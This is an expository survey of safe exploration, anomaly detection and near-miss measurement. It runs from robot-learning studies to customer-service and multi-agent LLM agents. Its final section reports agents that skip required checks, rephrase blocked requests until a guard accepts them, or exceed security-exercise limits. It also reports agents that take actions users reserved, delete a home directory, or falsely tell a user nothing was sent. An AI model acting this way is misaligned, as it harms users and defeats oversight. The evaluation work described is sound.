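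A machine can learn about danger from harmless failures in a practice world, if what it learns there carries over. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent run for 4,000 episodes in a 10-by-10 grid with a moving obstacle. They marked the states from which it had hit the obstacle within two steps, and trained a classifier to recognise such states from the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and obstacle were facing. None of these inputs refers to a particular square, so the classifier also works in larger grids with a different layout. When the classifier detects danger there, the agent stops exploring and follows a hand-written rule to wait or get out of the way. The agent had significantly fewer collisions as a result, although the best classifier was right only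 92% of the time. The method would not carry over to an obstacle that moved faster than the one in the practice grid.

More recent work still depends on the starting data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) examines how the amount and quality of that data affect later safe learning, and finds that agents need enough demonstrations to learn the best safe policies. It proposes having an agent collect the data itself, without demonstrations or hand-designed controllers, and notes that the data must balance variety against good performance. If the data contained only excellent runs, the critic would have no examples from most of the state space, including the dangerous parts.

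### Learning from the approach to failure

A yes-or-no failure signal is slow to learn from because most runs produce the same answer. The signal is "no failure" whether the cart brakes at 5 m and stops or brakes at 1.1 m and stops 10 cm short of the edge, so the learner can't tell from it that the second run was nearly a disaster. Suppose instead that the penalty rises steadily from 0 for stopping half a metre from the edge to 1 for reaching it. Stopping 10 cm short then gets a penalty of 0.8, and the learner can improve without a fall.

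Lipton and colleagues found some evidence for this. Showing the agent its past deaths more often during training, without marking the states before them, worked no better than the standard algorithm. Marking the states before each death did help, but only if the marked stretch was long enough. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, some agents with a short stretch kept failing because their danger networks gave a warning for exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In the more successful runs, the network often gave intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that this gradation gave the agent more to learn from.

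Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) make a more direct comparison in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach targets without a map, using a few laser readings to detect obstacles. Their graded penalty starts from simple rules, such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward". When a rule covers the robot's situation, the algorithm samples many similar situations and works out what the current policy would do in each. The penalty is the share of these in which the policy would break the rule. If the robot reaches an unsafe state that no rule covers, the algorithm creates a new rule against taking the same action in nearby states.

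The robot doesn't have to visit the sampled situations, so it can learn about many of them from one close approach. Checking the policy exactly took more than two and a half minutes, while an estimate from 100 samples took about a twentieth of a second and came within one percentage point of the exact result.

Marchesini and colleagues then tested the trained robots in an unfamiliar environment, where they could pass through obstacles but incurred a cost for doing so.

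| Training signal | Targets reached | Collision cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Task reward and a penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Task reward and the graded penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Task reward and a limit on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The graded penalty reduced the collision cost by 30% compared with the collision penalty, and the robot also reached more targets. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the graded version also had hand-written rules about obstacles. The researchers left those rules out of a test with a simulated drone, and the graded penalty still gave the best balance of reward and safety. In formal checks of the robots trained among obstacles they could pass through, the graded penalty led to fewer rule violations overall, but its advantage over the collision penalty on each single rule was smaller than the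 variation between runs.

Graded penalties can also lower the average reward, though Lipton and colleagues prove that theirs lowers it by at most λε, where λ is the size of the penalty and ε is how often the best policy visits states marked as dangerous. A machine that never needs to go near danger loses nothing. But if the cart's job is to load crates at the edge, it might spend 30% of its time in such states. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a penalty of 0.5, it could lose up to 0.15 per step.

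### Judging imagined behaviour

A machine with a good enough model of its surroundings can make its dangerous mistakes in simulation. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea in a method called ReQueST. The method first learns from recorded behaviour to predict what each action will do, then uses those predictions to generate imaginary runs. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the method trains a reward model on the labels. The machine starts work only when the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

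ReQueST doesn't generate these runs at random. It looks for four kinds of behaviour:

- Behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, since a label there will teach the most.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where the model wrongly approves of something.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has already judged.

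In a car-racing game, the car left the road as fast as it could in the lowest-reward run. In the run with the most disagreement, it drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. With this second run, ReQueST generated a query about something very like a near miss without putting a car at risk.

Reddy and colleagues tested safety in a navigation task. The agent trained in one corner of a square, far from a trap in the opposite corner, and then started its test runs right beside the trap. Agents that learned only from labels on their real experience never learned that the trap existed, and 75% of their test runs ended in it. ReQueST could generate any position in the square for labeling, so it learned about the trap and its agent never entered it. However, a program supplied the labels, and the task was very simple.

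ReQueST also needs data to train its model. Reddy and colleagues used data from random behaviour, which may itself visit unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so those visits need not be repeated for each task, and that engineers could use safe demonstrations instead.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) did use human demonstrations in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent saw a 3D arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but stay safe. The system learned from their recordings to generate realistic video of what would happen next. People then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each that rated how good or bad every moment was, with negative values near the edge.

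The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before.

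That was possible because the contractors could mark the area near the edge as bad. Some hazards have no such area, and Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is fine until the grip opens. They suggest letting the system learn from dropped plastic cups, in the hope that it will apply the lesson to porcelain.

The curves also gave much better results than simple labels. An agent trained on the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imaginary runs showed an apple being eaten. This is evidence that graded feedback helped the agent learn the task, but not that it made the agent safer.

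The larger limitation is that ReQueST can only simulate what its model has learned to predict. A model of the cart trained on dry floors will predict that the cart stops within 1 m on a wet one. People would approve the simulated run, but the real cart would go over the edge. Twenty contractors could cover a small arena, but Rahtz and colleagues point out that few people can fly a helicopter safely, and that ordinary flying would not teach a model how a helicopter behaves during aerobatics. Their method also needs people to recognise danger when they see it. The researchers expect this to become harder if future AI systems tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect.

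### How many failures are unavoidable

These methods all reduce failures by using outside knowledge, such as a practice world, a file of past collisions or a person's judgement. A simple calculation shows how much that knowledge helps. Suppose the cart must learn how late it can brake at 2 m/s. It can start braking at any of 100 distances from the edge, spaced 0.1 m apart from 0.1 m to 10 m. It stops in time from 1 m or more, so nine of the 100 choices end in a fall.

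| What the cart knows or measures | How it searches | Runs | Falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only whether it fell | Tries every distance | 100 | 9 |
| Also that braking earlier is never worse | Halves the remaining range each time | 6 | 2 |
| Also that 10 m is safe | Starts at 10 m and moves in by 0.1 m | 92 | 1 |
| Also how far it travelled while braking | Brakes once at 10 m | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a result at one distance gives no information about any other. The only way to identify an unsafe distance is for the cart to fall from there, so any algorithm needs at least nine falls to find all the safe distances. A cart that never moved would avoid every fall but deliver nothing. The minimum applies to a machine that has to learn everything it is allowed to do.

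Starting from a known safe point reduces the falls from two to one, but it takes 92 runs instead of six. Measuring the braking distance prevents the remaining fall, and the cart never comes within 9 m of the edge. The measurement helps only if the floor near the edge is like the floor where the cart tested its brakes.

Points of no return further raise the minimum number of falls. Suppose the cart is 0.1 m from the edge, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and goes over while coasting. The learner now knows that coasting fails from that state, but braking might have saved the cart. If the cart can speed up, coast or brake, a learner with no other knowledge needs three falls from that state, one for each action, to establish that no action prevents a fall and that the mistake happened earlier.

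Chance makes safety harder to prove. One fall shows that an action can fail, but no number of successes rules out a fall. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below 1%, the cart would need 299 runs in a row without one. If the true chance is 1%, it will probably fall before completing them.

Some methods use a safe starting region to avoid all failures during training. As Rahtz and colleagues describe it, an algorithm by Luo and Ma starts with a policy that is safe but does very little, then gradually allows it to do more while guaranteeing that it stays out of unsafe states. The user has to specify those states in advance, so the algorithm can learn how much the machine can safely do around a known hazard but can't discover a new one.

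A starting region is also safe only under the conditions in which somebody established its safety. A critic trained only on dry floors may still rate braking at 1 m as low risk on a wet floor. Srinivasan and colleagues leave handling such unfamiliar inputs to future work. One option is a novelty detector, which could warn the cart that the floor has changed even if the cart has never fallen on a wet one.

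## Anomaly signals: when unfamiliar stands in for unsafe

Engineers can build an anomaly signal entirely from records of ordinary, successful runs, so nobody has to list hazards, cause accidents or press a stop button. But the signal measures only unfamiliarity, and it works as a safety device only if the unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied this idea to a camera-guided robot. A neural network let it drive 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar kinds of surroundings. When a second network detected that the camera image looked new, the robot went back to driving cautiously while it collected more training data. Richter, in *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, reports that the system could start with no training and gradually expand the kinds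 of places it treated as familiar.

### Reconstruction error

Richter and Roy's novelty check was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. A network trained only on ordinary inputs should rebuild those well and strange ones badly. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) describes a simple way to set the alarm threshold, which is to take a high percentile of the errors on the training data.

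Suppose the cart measures its speed from its wheels and from its camera, and an autoencoder has to compress the two readings into one number. The readings normally agree, so the autoencoder learns to keep their average and rebuild both from it. If the wheels lock on a wet floor while the cart slides at 2 m/s, the wheel reading is 0 and the camera reading is 2 m/s. The autoencoder rebuilds both as 1 m/s, so each is off by 1 m/s, while the normal error is close to 0. This larger error reveals the slide even though no earlier run contained one.

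If the cart runs away down a ramp at 20 m/s, both readings are 20, the autoencoder rebuilds both as 20, and the error is zero, even though the cart has never gone faster than 2 m/s before. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every well-trained linear autoencoder perfectly rebuilds some inputs that are arbitrarily far from its training data. The paper also reports similar failures in non-linear networks.

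The flaw may matter in practice. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tested several detectors on recordings of a robot arm doing ten household and industrial tasks, measuring how often each detector scored an abnormal frame higher than a normal one. The autoencoder did so 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, though it reached 81% on a separate soldering task. The paper's own method, which compares each image with stored features of successful demonstrations, scored 70.5% and 86.7% respectively.

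### Disagreement among models

Engineers can also train several models on the same data, each starting from different random values, and measure how much their predictions differ. Training makes their predictions similar where there is plenty of data, but nothing does so elsewhere.

Some uncertainty comes from noise, and more data wouldn't remove it. Suppose three models predict how far the cart will travel while braking. On a familiar but bumpy floor, all three may predict somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 m. On an unknown floor, they may confidently predict 1 m, 1.5 m and 2.2 m. Only the second case shows a lack of experience. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two with the score

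u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where each prediction is a probability distribution and H, its entropy, measures how spread out it is. On the bumpy floor the two terms are almost equal, so u is close to zero. On the unknown floor each prediction is narrow but their average is wide, so u is large.

The score has to apply to the action as well as the predicted result. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose model was trained without any examples of it entering a forbidden area. When the model simulates the car driving in, it predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. A check on the predicted position alone would find nothing unusual.

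### A threshold with a guarantee

Both kinds of score need a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a known limit on false alarms. A simple version works like this:

1. Record N successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Note the highest anomaly score in each run.
3. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of false alarms.

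*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and an α of 5%. Since 0.95 × 20 = 19, the threshold is the score that ranks 19th from the lowest, which is the highest of the 19. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of the 20, so the chance that it sets off a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

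This argument holds only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states a similar bound for runs that are independent and come from the same distribution. New lighting in the warehouse would violate either assumption.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) points out that many individual detectors will exceed the limit. With 19 calibration runs and an α of 5%, there is about a 14% chance that the threshold will give false alarms on more than 10% of successful runs.

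More importantly, this guarantee doesn't cover failures. A detector that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% limit, so only tests can show how many failures a detector catches.

### Detecting failures after training only on successes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, ran such tests with robots trained on human demonstrations. They trained several kinds of detector only on successful runs and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during a run. The tasks included fitting a square onto a peg in simulation and folding a towel with two real arms.

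The best detector in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing would score 50%. Choosing the best detector after testing inflates these averages, and the hardware tests used 50 runs, compared with 2,000 in simulation. Still, the detectors learned without examples of failure, and a single robot failed at the peg task in at least six ways.

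The alarms often came when the gripper dropped the square or a fold failed. That is early enough to stop a robot from carrying on uselessly, but with the same timing, the cart's alarm would sound as the cart went over the edge.

The detectors did worst in new conditions. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, most detectors calibrated on normal runs gave too many alarms, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successes from the new setting helped, but engineers can't do that until the robot has succeeded there. Some of the flagged successes were slow and jerky, so a supervisor might have wanted to know about them anyway.

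### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

One simple response to an anomaly alarm is to forbid unfamiliar states altogether. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa end a training run whenever the learner enters a state that a demonstrator rarely or never visited. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, they prove that the best remaining policy earns at most H × p less than the demonstrator, where H is the number of steps in a run and p is the sum of the demonstrator's chances of visiting each forbidden state. With 200 steps and a p of 1%, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 200. The loss may be larger when measured against the best possible policy, because that policy could pass through states the demonstrator never visited.

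Seo and colleagues build unfamiliarity into a latent safety filter, which works on a model's compressed description of camera images. The original filter, from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), learns to recognise failures in this description and then works backwards to the states that lead to them. Seo and colleagues add every state whose u is above a conformal threshold to the failure set, so the unsafe set also includes states from which the robot can no longer avoid reaching an unfamiliar state.

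They tested this on a simulated arm, using 1,000 starting positions. The arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| What the filter counts as failure | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states, learned from successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
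| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a score that doesn't separate out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

A filter based on novelty alone prevented about as many failures as one based on examples of failure, and combining the two worked better than either. The robot still failed one time in five with the combined filter. The filter in the last row treats noise as unfamiliarity. It prevented slightly more failures, but the robot often didn't finish.

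The results also depend on the threshold. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut that to 43%.

Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears while it works. Their filter therefore guards against unfamiliar situations that the robot's own actions would cause. It isn't designed to handle outside disturbances, such as a forklift suddenly driving into view.

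A filter also can't react to anything the compressed description leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* demonstrates this with a ball in a simulated maze where a block could appear in different places. These filters had learned from labelled hazards, so their designers could calibrate them to miss only about 2% of hazards. One filter used the same description as the robot's planner. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one, although the block was visible in the images. It met the 2% target overall but missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block, and it refused 30% of safe actions.

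A filter with its own description, trained only on safety labels, distinguished 86% of the pairs. It missed 3% of the block hazards and rejected 16% of safe actions. With this filter, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the runs where that was possible, as often as with no filter. With the other filter, it did so in 39%. These figures come from one maze, but they show that a filter can have a low overall miss rate and still miss a particular hazard much more often.

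### When unfamiliar and unsafe come apart

An anomaly detector that treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe is right when a situation is familiar and safe, or unfamiliar and unsafe. It wrongly flags situations that are unfamiliar but safe, and it misses those that are familiar but unsafe.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | The cart brakes 5 m from the edge on a dry floor. No alarm, correctly. | The cart brakes 1.5 m from the edge, as it always has, on a platform that could be wet. No alarm. |
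| Unfamiliar | Somebody has hung a new poster on the wall. False alarm. | The floor is wet for the first time. Alarm, correctly. |

At 2 m/s, braking 1.5 m from the edge is enough on a dry floor, but the cart needs 2 m on a wet one. If the platform has always been dry, the records contain thousands of such stops and no accidents. The more often the cart brakes this late, the more normal the detector rates it. On the first wet day, the two speed readings will differ once the wheels slip, but by then the cart will be too close to the edge to stop.

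Retraining can make the detector miss more hazards. If the cart crosses a wet floor ten times without falling and the engineers add those runs to the records, the detector will stop giving alarms on wet floors. Retraining can also hide slow changes. Brake pads wear so gradually that each week looks like the one before, so a detector that the engineers update every week may never give an alarm.

### Asking a language model whether it matters

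Harmless novelty is easier to deal with, because a second check can examine whatever the detector flags. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) used a small language model to compare descriptions of a drone's observations with descriptions from past flights. When nothing similar was found, a larger model assessed whether the anomaly was dangerous. In one flight, the drone encountered a keyboard on the ground for the first time. The detector flagged it, the larger model classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

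GPT-4 was given written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. When it reasoned step by step, it called for a safety response in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 65% and 6% without that reasoning. But a reasoned answer took 19 seconds on average, which is far too long for a moving machine. Sinha and colleagues therefore had a drone keep several escape routes open while it waited for the answer. In 500 simulated emergencies, it always reached the landing place the model chose. A drone that started planning its escape only after detecting the danger succeeded 15% of the time.

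*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) moves the slow reasoning to periods of normal operation, when the model can identify possible failures in advance. This comes close to having a machine write its own hazard list while it operates.

Language models can also help detect anomalies when every object is familiar but the combination is not. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a car that encountered a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights and detected a stream of traffic lights passing through the car.

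Rolland and colleagues added a similar check to their robot arm detector. They gave a vision-language model the current image, a matching image from a successful demonstration, and a map of the areas that looked unusual. The full system flagged 85.8% of the observations that showed a failure and did not flag 74.8% of the others. The check removed many false alarms, such as those caused by stray screws on the work surface, but it also dismissed a few real failures.

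General accuracy may be the wrong basis for choosing a model. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three models on 34,912 frames recorded by mobile robots. Qwen was best at classifying situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, but InternVL was better at warning early in several set-ups.

### A hundred alarms for one danger

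Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous steps and gives a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. In a million steps, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and gives 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106.

A cart that makes 20 decisions a second would give a false alarm every five seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. If a second check were as good as GPT-4's on the air taxi scenes, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would leave about 1,000 false alarms and 85 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 13 would be real. The two checks together would miss 15 of the 100 dangerous steps.

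A supervisor who checks a hundred alarms and finds nothing will expect to find nothing the next time. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. People surrounded by beeping monitors respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch alarms off. The supervisor isn't careless, because each alarm means less than a 1% chance of danger. But if she ignores a real alarm and the cart happens to survive, the records will again show a safe run.

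A machine that stops itself doesn't depend on a tired supervisor, but it still has false alarms. In 61% of the maze runs, the filter that had no information about the block kept the ball from touching anything but also from reaching its goal. A company whose cart behaved like that would soon raise the threshold or switch the filter off.

### From alarms to named hazards

False alarms are much less disruptive when nobody has to act on them immediately. Suppose the cart makes 1,000 runs a week, three of them on a wet floor. An engineer can rank the runs by their highest anomaly score and watch recordings of the top 20, so her workload stays the same however many runs look unusual. If the three wet runs are among the 20, she spends about an hour on the 17 harmless recordings, but she can then add "wet floor" to the hazard list, measure the cart's braking on wet floors and have the controller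 brake at least 2 m from the edge.

Xu and colleagues suggest something similar for robot arms. Engineers would study the moments around each alarm to find out what kinds of failure occur. Novelty can also help choose which runs people should label, as in RLSF, and which of an AI agent's transcripts they should read.

Ranking runs by novelty will put routine dangers at the bottom, so the engineer should also watch some ordinary runs chosen at random. In those runs, she may notice that the cart always brakes at 1.5 m and ask what would happen if it rained.

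## Near misses of AI agents

An engineer can measure from recordings how close the cart came to the edge. A software agent is a language model that acts by using tools, such as a booking system or a payment service. It leaves a written record of every action, but that record contains no distances, and cancelling the wrong flight takes the same command as cancelling the right one. To count an agent's near misses, researchers therefore need another definition of closeness. Some look for required checks that the agent skipped, and others look for restrictions that were lost when one agent passed work to another.

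### The right result without the check

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle requests from an airline's customers. One rule lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. Suppose a customer writes that she booked this morning and wants to cancel. The agent should look up the booking time, but it cancels without checking. If she is telling the truth, the final database is correct, and the agent passes a test that checks only the database.

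Rabinovich and colleagues define a near miss as a run that ends correctly although the agent skipped a check that the rules required. In one of their examples, from a clinic's appointment service, almost every agent calculated the payment without checking the membership when a customer mentioned being a Gold member.

Under this definition, whether an action counts as a near miss depends on what the agent knew when it acted. By the same standard, a driver who crosses a junction without looking has a near miss even if the road is empty.

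The detection method builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns an organisation's written rules into small programs, each guarding one type of action. It works like this:

1. Find every action in the record that changed something, such as a cancellation.
2. Run the guard program for that action and note which facts it looks up.
3. Search the earlier part of the record for the same lookup, or for another that would have given the agent the same fact.
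4. If there is none, and the run ended correctly, count a near miss.

One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the best version of the search matched those labels perfectly. The team then ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Among runs in which the agent changed a record, the near-miss rate was 8.4% for Qwen2.5-72b, 8.6% for GPT-oss-120b, 12.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, 14.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 14.4% for Kimi K2.5 and 17.3% for GPT-5-chat. Qwen's rate makes it look better than it was, because it changed records in far more runs than the other models did, often when it shouldn't have. The step agents skipped most often was checking that a new flight was available before moving a customer onto it.

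The models with more near misses didn't break the rules more often. GPT-5-chat, for example, had the highest near-miss rate but the lowest rate of detected violations. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and there is also reason not to expect one, because harm depends on the customers as well as the agent.

Suppose 10,000 customers a month ask to cancel, the agent skips the date check for 12% of them, and 1% of customers give a false date. About 12 customers a month will get a cancellation they weren't entitled to. If someone then posts on a travel forum that the agent never checks, and the share of false dates rises to 30%, wrongful cancellations will rise to 360. Near misses will fall from 1,188 to 840, because a skipped check counts as a near miss only if the customer's date was true. An airline that tracked only near misses would think things were improving. It should count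 all 1,200 skipped checks, whatever happened afterwards.

### Rates that depend on the detector

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a similar definition but counts actions instead of runs. Its guard is a second language model that reads the whole conversation before each change to a record, then either allows the change or sends it back with a note about the missing step. The table covers airline tasks that needed a change and shows the share of completed changes for which the agent had skipped a required lookup.

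| Guard | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.8% | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| ToolGuard | 38.5% | 35.5% | 22.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 29.1% | 4.2% | 15.9% |

ToolGuard raised the near-miss rate for all three models. Kang and colleagues suspect that a blocked agent changes the details of its request and tries again until the guard accepts it, still without looking anything up. ToolGuard does its own lookups before it accepts a request, which makes the increase less alarming. But the increase shows that an agent can learn to rely on its guard, which would matter if somebody later removed the guard.

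*POLICYGUIDE* (2026), by the same three researchers, extended the count to an online shop and a telephone company. PolicyGuide turns the rules into a flowchart, tracks where each request stands, and tells the agent the next step whenever the customer writes. With GPT-5.4 and no guard, a required lookup was missing for 25.4% of changes in successful airline runs and 47.6% in successful shop runs. PolicyGuide reduced these to 15.6% and 34.7%.

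PolicyGuard's near-miss rate on airline tasks in this second study was 32.5%, worse than with no guard, although the first study had found an improvement. The second study counts only runs that ended correctly. If a guard helps difficult runs end correctly, their skipped lookups are now counted, so the near-miss rate can rise even as the agent gets better. This may explain the reversal, and it makes near-miss rates from different studies hard to compare.

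For the telephone company, the near-miss rate was zero with every system, but only because the detector checks for lookups in the company's database. Many of the required steps, such as agreeing a price or restarting the device before testing it again, take place in the conversation or on the customer's phone. Two of the researchers therefore wrote out the required steps and their order by hand, then checked 160 runs of each system.

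| System | Runs that ended correctly | Of those, runs that followed every required step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 79 | 28 |
| Flowchart included in the agent's own instructions | 78 | 63 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

By this stricter standard, 51 of the 79 successful runs without a guard (65%) were near misses, instead of none. The second row is the best evidence that near misses are worth counting. An agent with the flowchart in its instructions finished no more tasks than an agent without one, so comparing only final results would show no benefit. But the agent with the flowchart did 81% of its successful tasks properly, compared with 35% for the agent without it.

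Other studies have found the same kind of hidden event. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on the same family of customer-service tests. In 11 instances, the agent did a calculation without using the calculator tool that the rules required. In one of them, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, so the result did not show that it had skipped the tool.

Checking only an agent's results can miss an actual violation. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the permitted limits of a security exercise. An automatic check of results missed 331 of the 558 runs in which an agent crossed those limits. Searching the records for the exercise's secret answer would have caught 46 of the 331. To catch the other 285 automatically, the designers would have had to list every forbidden machine, alias and operation for every task, the same open-ended work that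 hazard lists always require. A language model acting as judge found those 285 runs instead. A judge still has to read the whole run, because steps that pass their individual checks can add up to a violation, as Kurady and colleagues showed.

### When a restriction goes missing

Companies increasingly use teams of agents, in which a lead agent divides up the work and writes instructions for the others. In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project folder, but a helper agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites this case as an example of a task's limits being lost when one agent hands the task to another.

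The MasDrift test contains 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks the agents to prepare something but reserves the final step. For example, the agents must check a company's pending bills and prepare a batch of payments, but must not pay anything until the user approves. They have access to the payment tools throughout. Nobody tries to trick the agents, so the only pressure to take the final step comes from their own tendency to finish the job.

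A near miss is a run in which a restriction was lost but no agent took a reserved action. A restriction counts as lost if an agent acts after receiving instructions in which the restriction is weakened or missing. Xu and colleagues used fixed rules to identify reserved actions and a language model to judge whether a restriction had been lost.

A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average, teams of equals in 0.7%, and teams under a supervisor in 11.7%, although the supervised teams also completed more of the work. The next table shows the results for the deepest hierarchy, which had three levels of supervisors above the workers. The near-miss figures are ranges because the published totals don't show how many runs had both a lost restriction and a reserved action.

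| Team | Restriction lost | Reserved action taken | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 23.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.3% | 33.5% | 0–1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.7% | 15.3% | 0–2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.2% | 26.2% | 0–9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 1.0% | 49.5–50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano workers | 67.5% | 39.5% | 28.0–67.5% |

Of the five single-model teams, the all-Sol team had by far the most near misses and the fewest accidents. A manager who used near misses to choose among the teams would have rejected it and might have chosen Qwen, whose agents took a reserved action in a third of all tasks.

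Across the 40 combinations of five models and eight kinds of team, the correlation between lost restrictions and reserved actions was −0.26. With only 40 points, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. It shows that the rate of lost restrictions was useless for ranking these teams, but not that losing restrictions makes a team safer.

One reason is that most of the reserved actions happened without a recorded loss of the restriction. Qwen's three-level team took a reserved action in 33.5% of runs and lost the restriction in only 1.3%, so in at least 32.2% of runs its agents took a reserved action although the judge had found the restriction intact. When Xu and colleagues tested the judge against human labels, it missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain the difference. Near misses of this kind can't predict accidents that begin in another way.

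The other reason is that a lost restriction does no harm if the agent at the end of the chain is careful. Averaged over the four kinds of hierarchy, all-Sol teams lost the restriction in 46.5% of runs and had a reserved-action rate of 1.0%. Teams with Sol leading Nano workers lost it in 50.9% of runs and had a reserved-action rate of 24.9%. So after a loss, Sol workers took a reserved action at most about 2% of the time, while Nano workers may have done so up to 49% of the time.

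Sol's near misses showed that only the workers' restraint protected the user from an accident. A company that switched to cheaper workers would have removed that protection, so the near misses were a warning about what could happen with a different team. Nuclear analysts account for this by asking what else would have had to fail for a near miss to become an accident, which a count of near misses alone doesn't show.

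These comparisons are between teams, and comparing runs of the same team could give a different result. In one run, a user wanted a child's vaccination record prepared for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The lead agent told two supervisors not to send it. One supervisor forwarded an empty message, and both of its workers sent the record. In the other branch, the instruction got through and the work stopped at the draft, so losing the instruction clearly mattered in this run. The lead agent then told the user that nothing had been sent.

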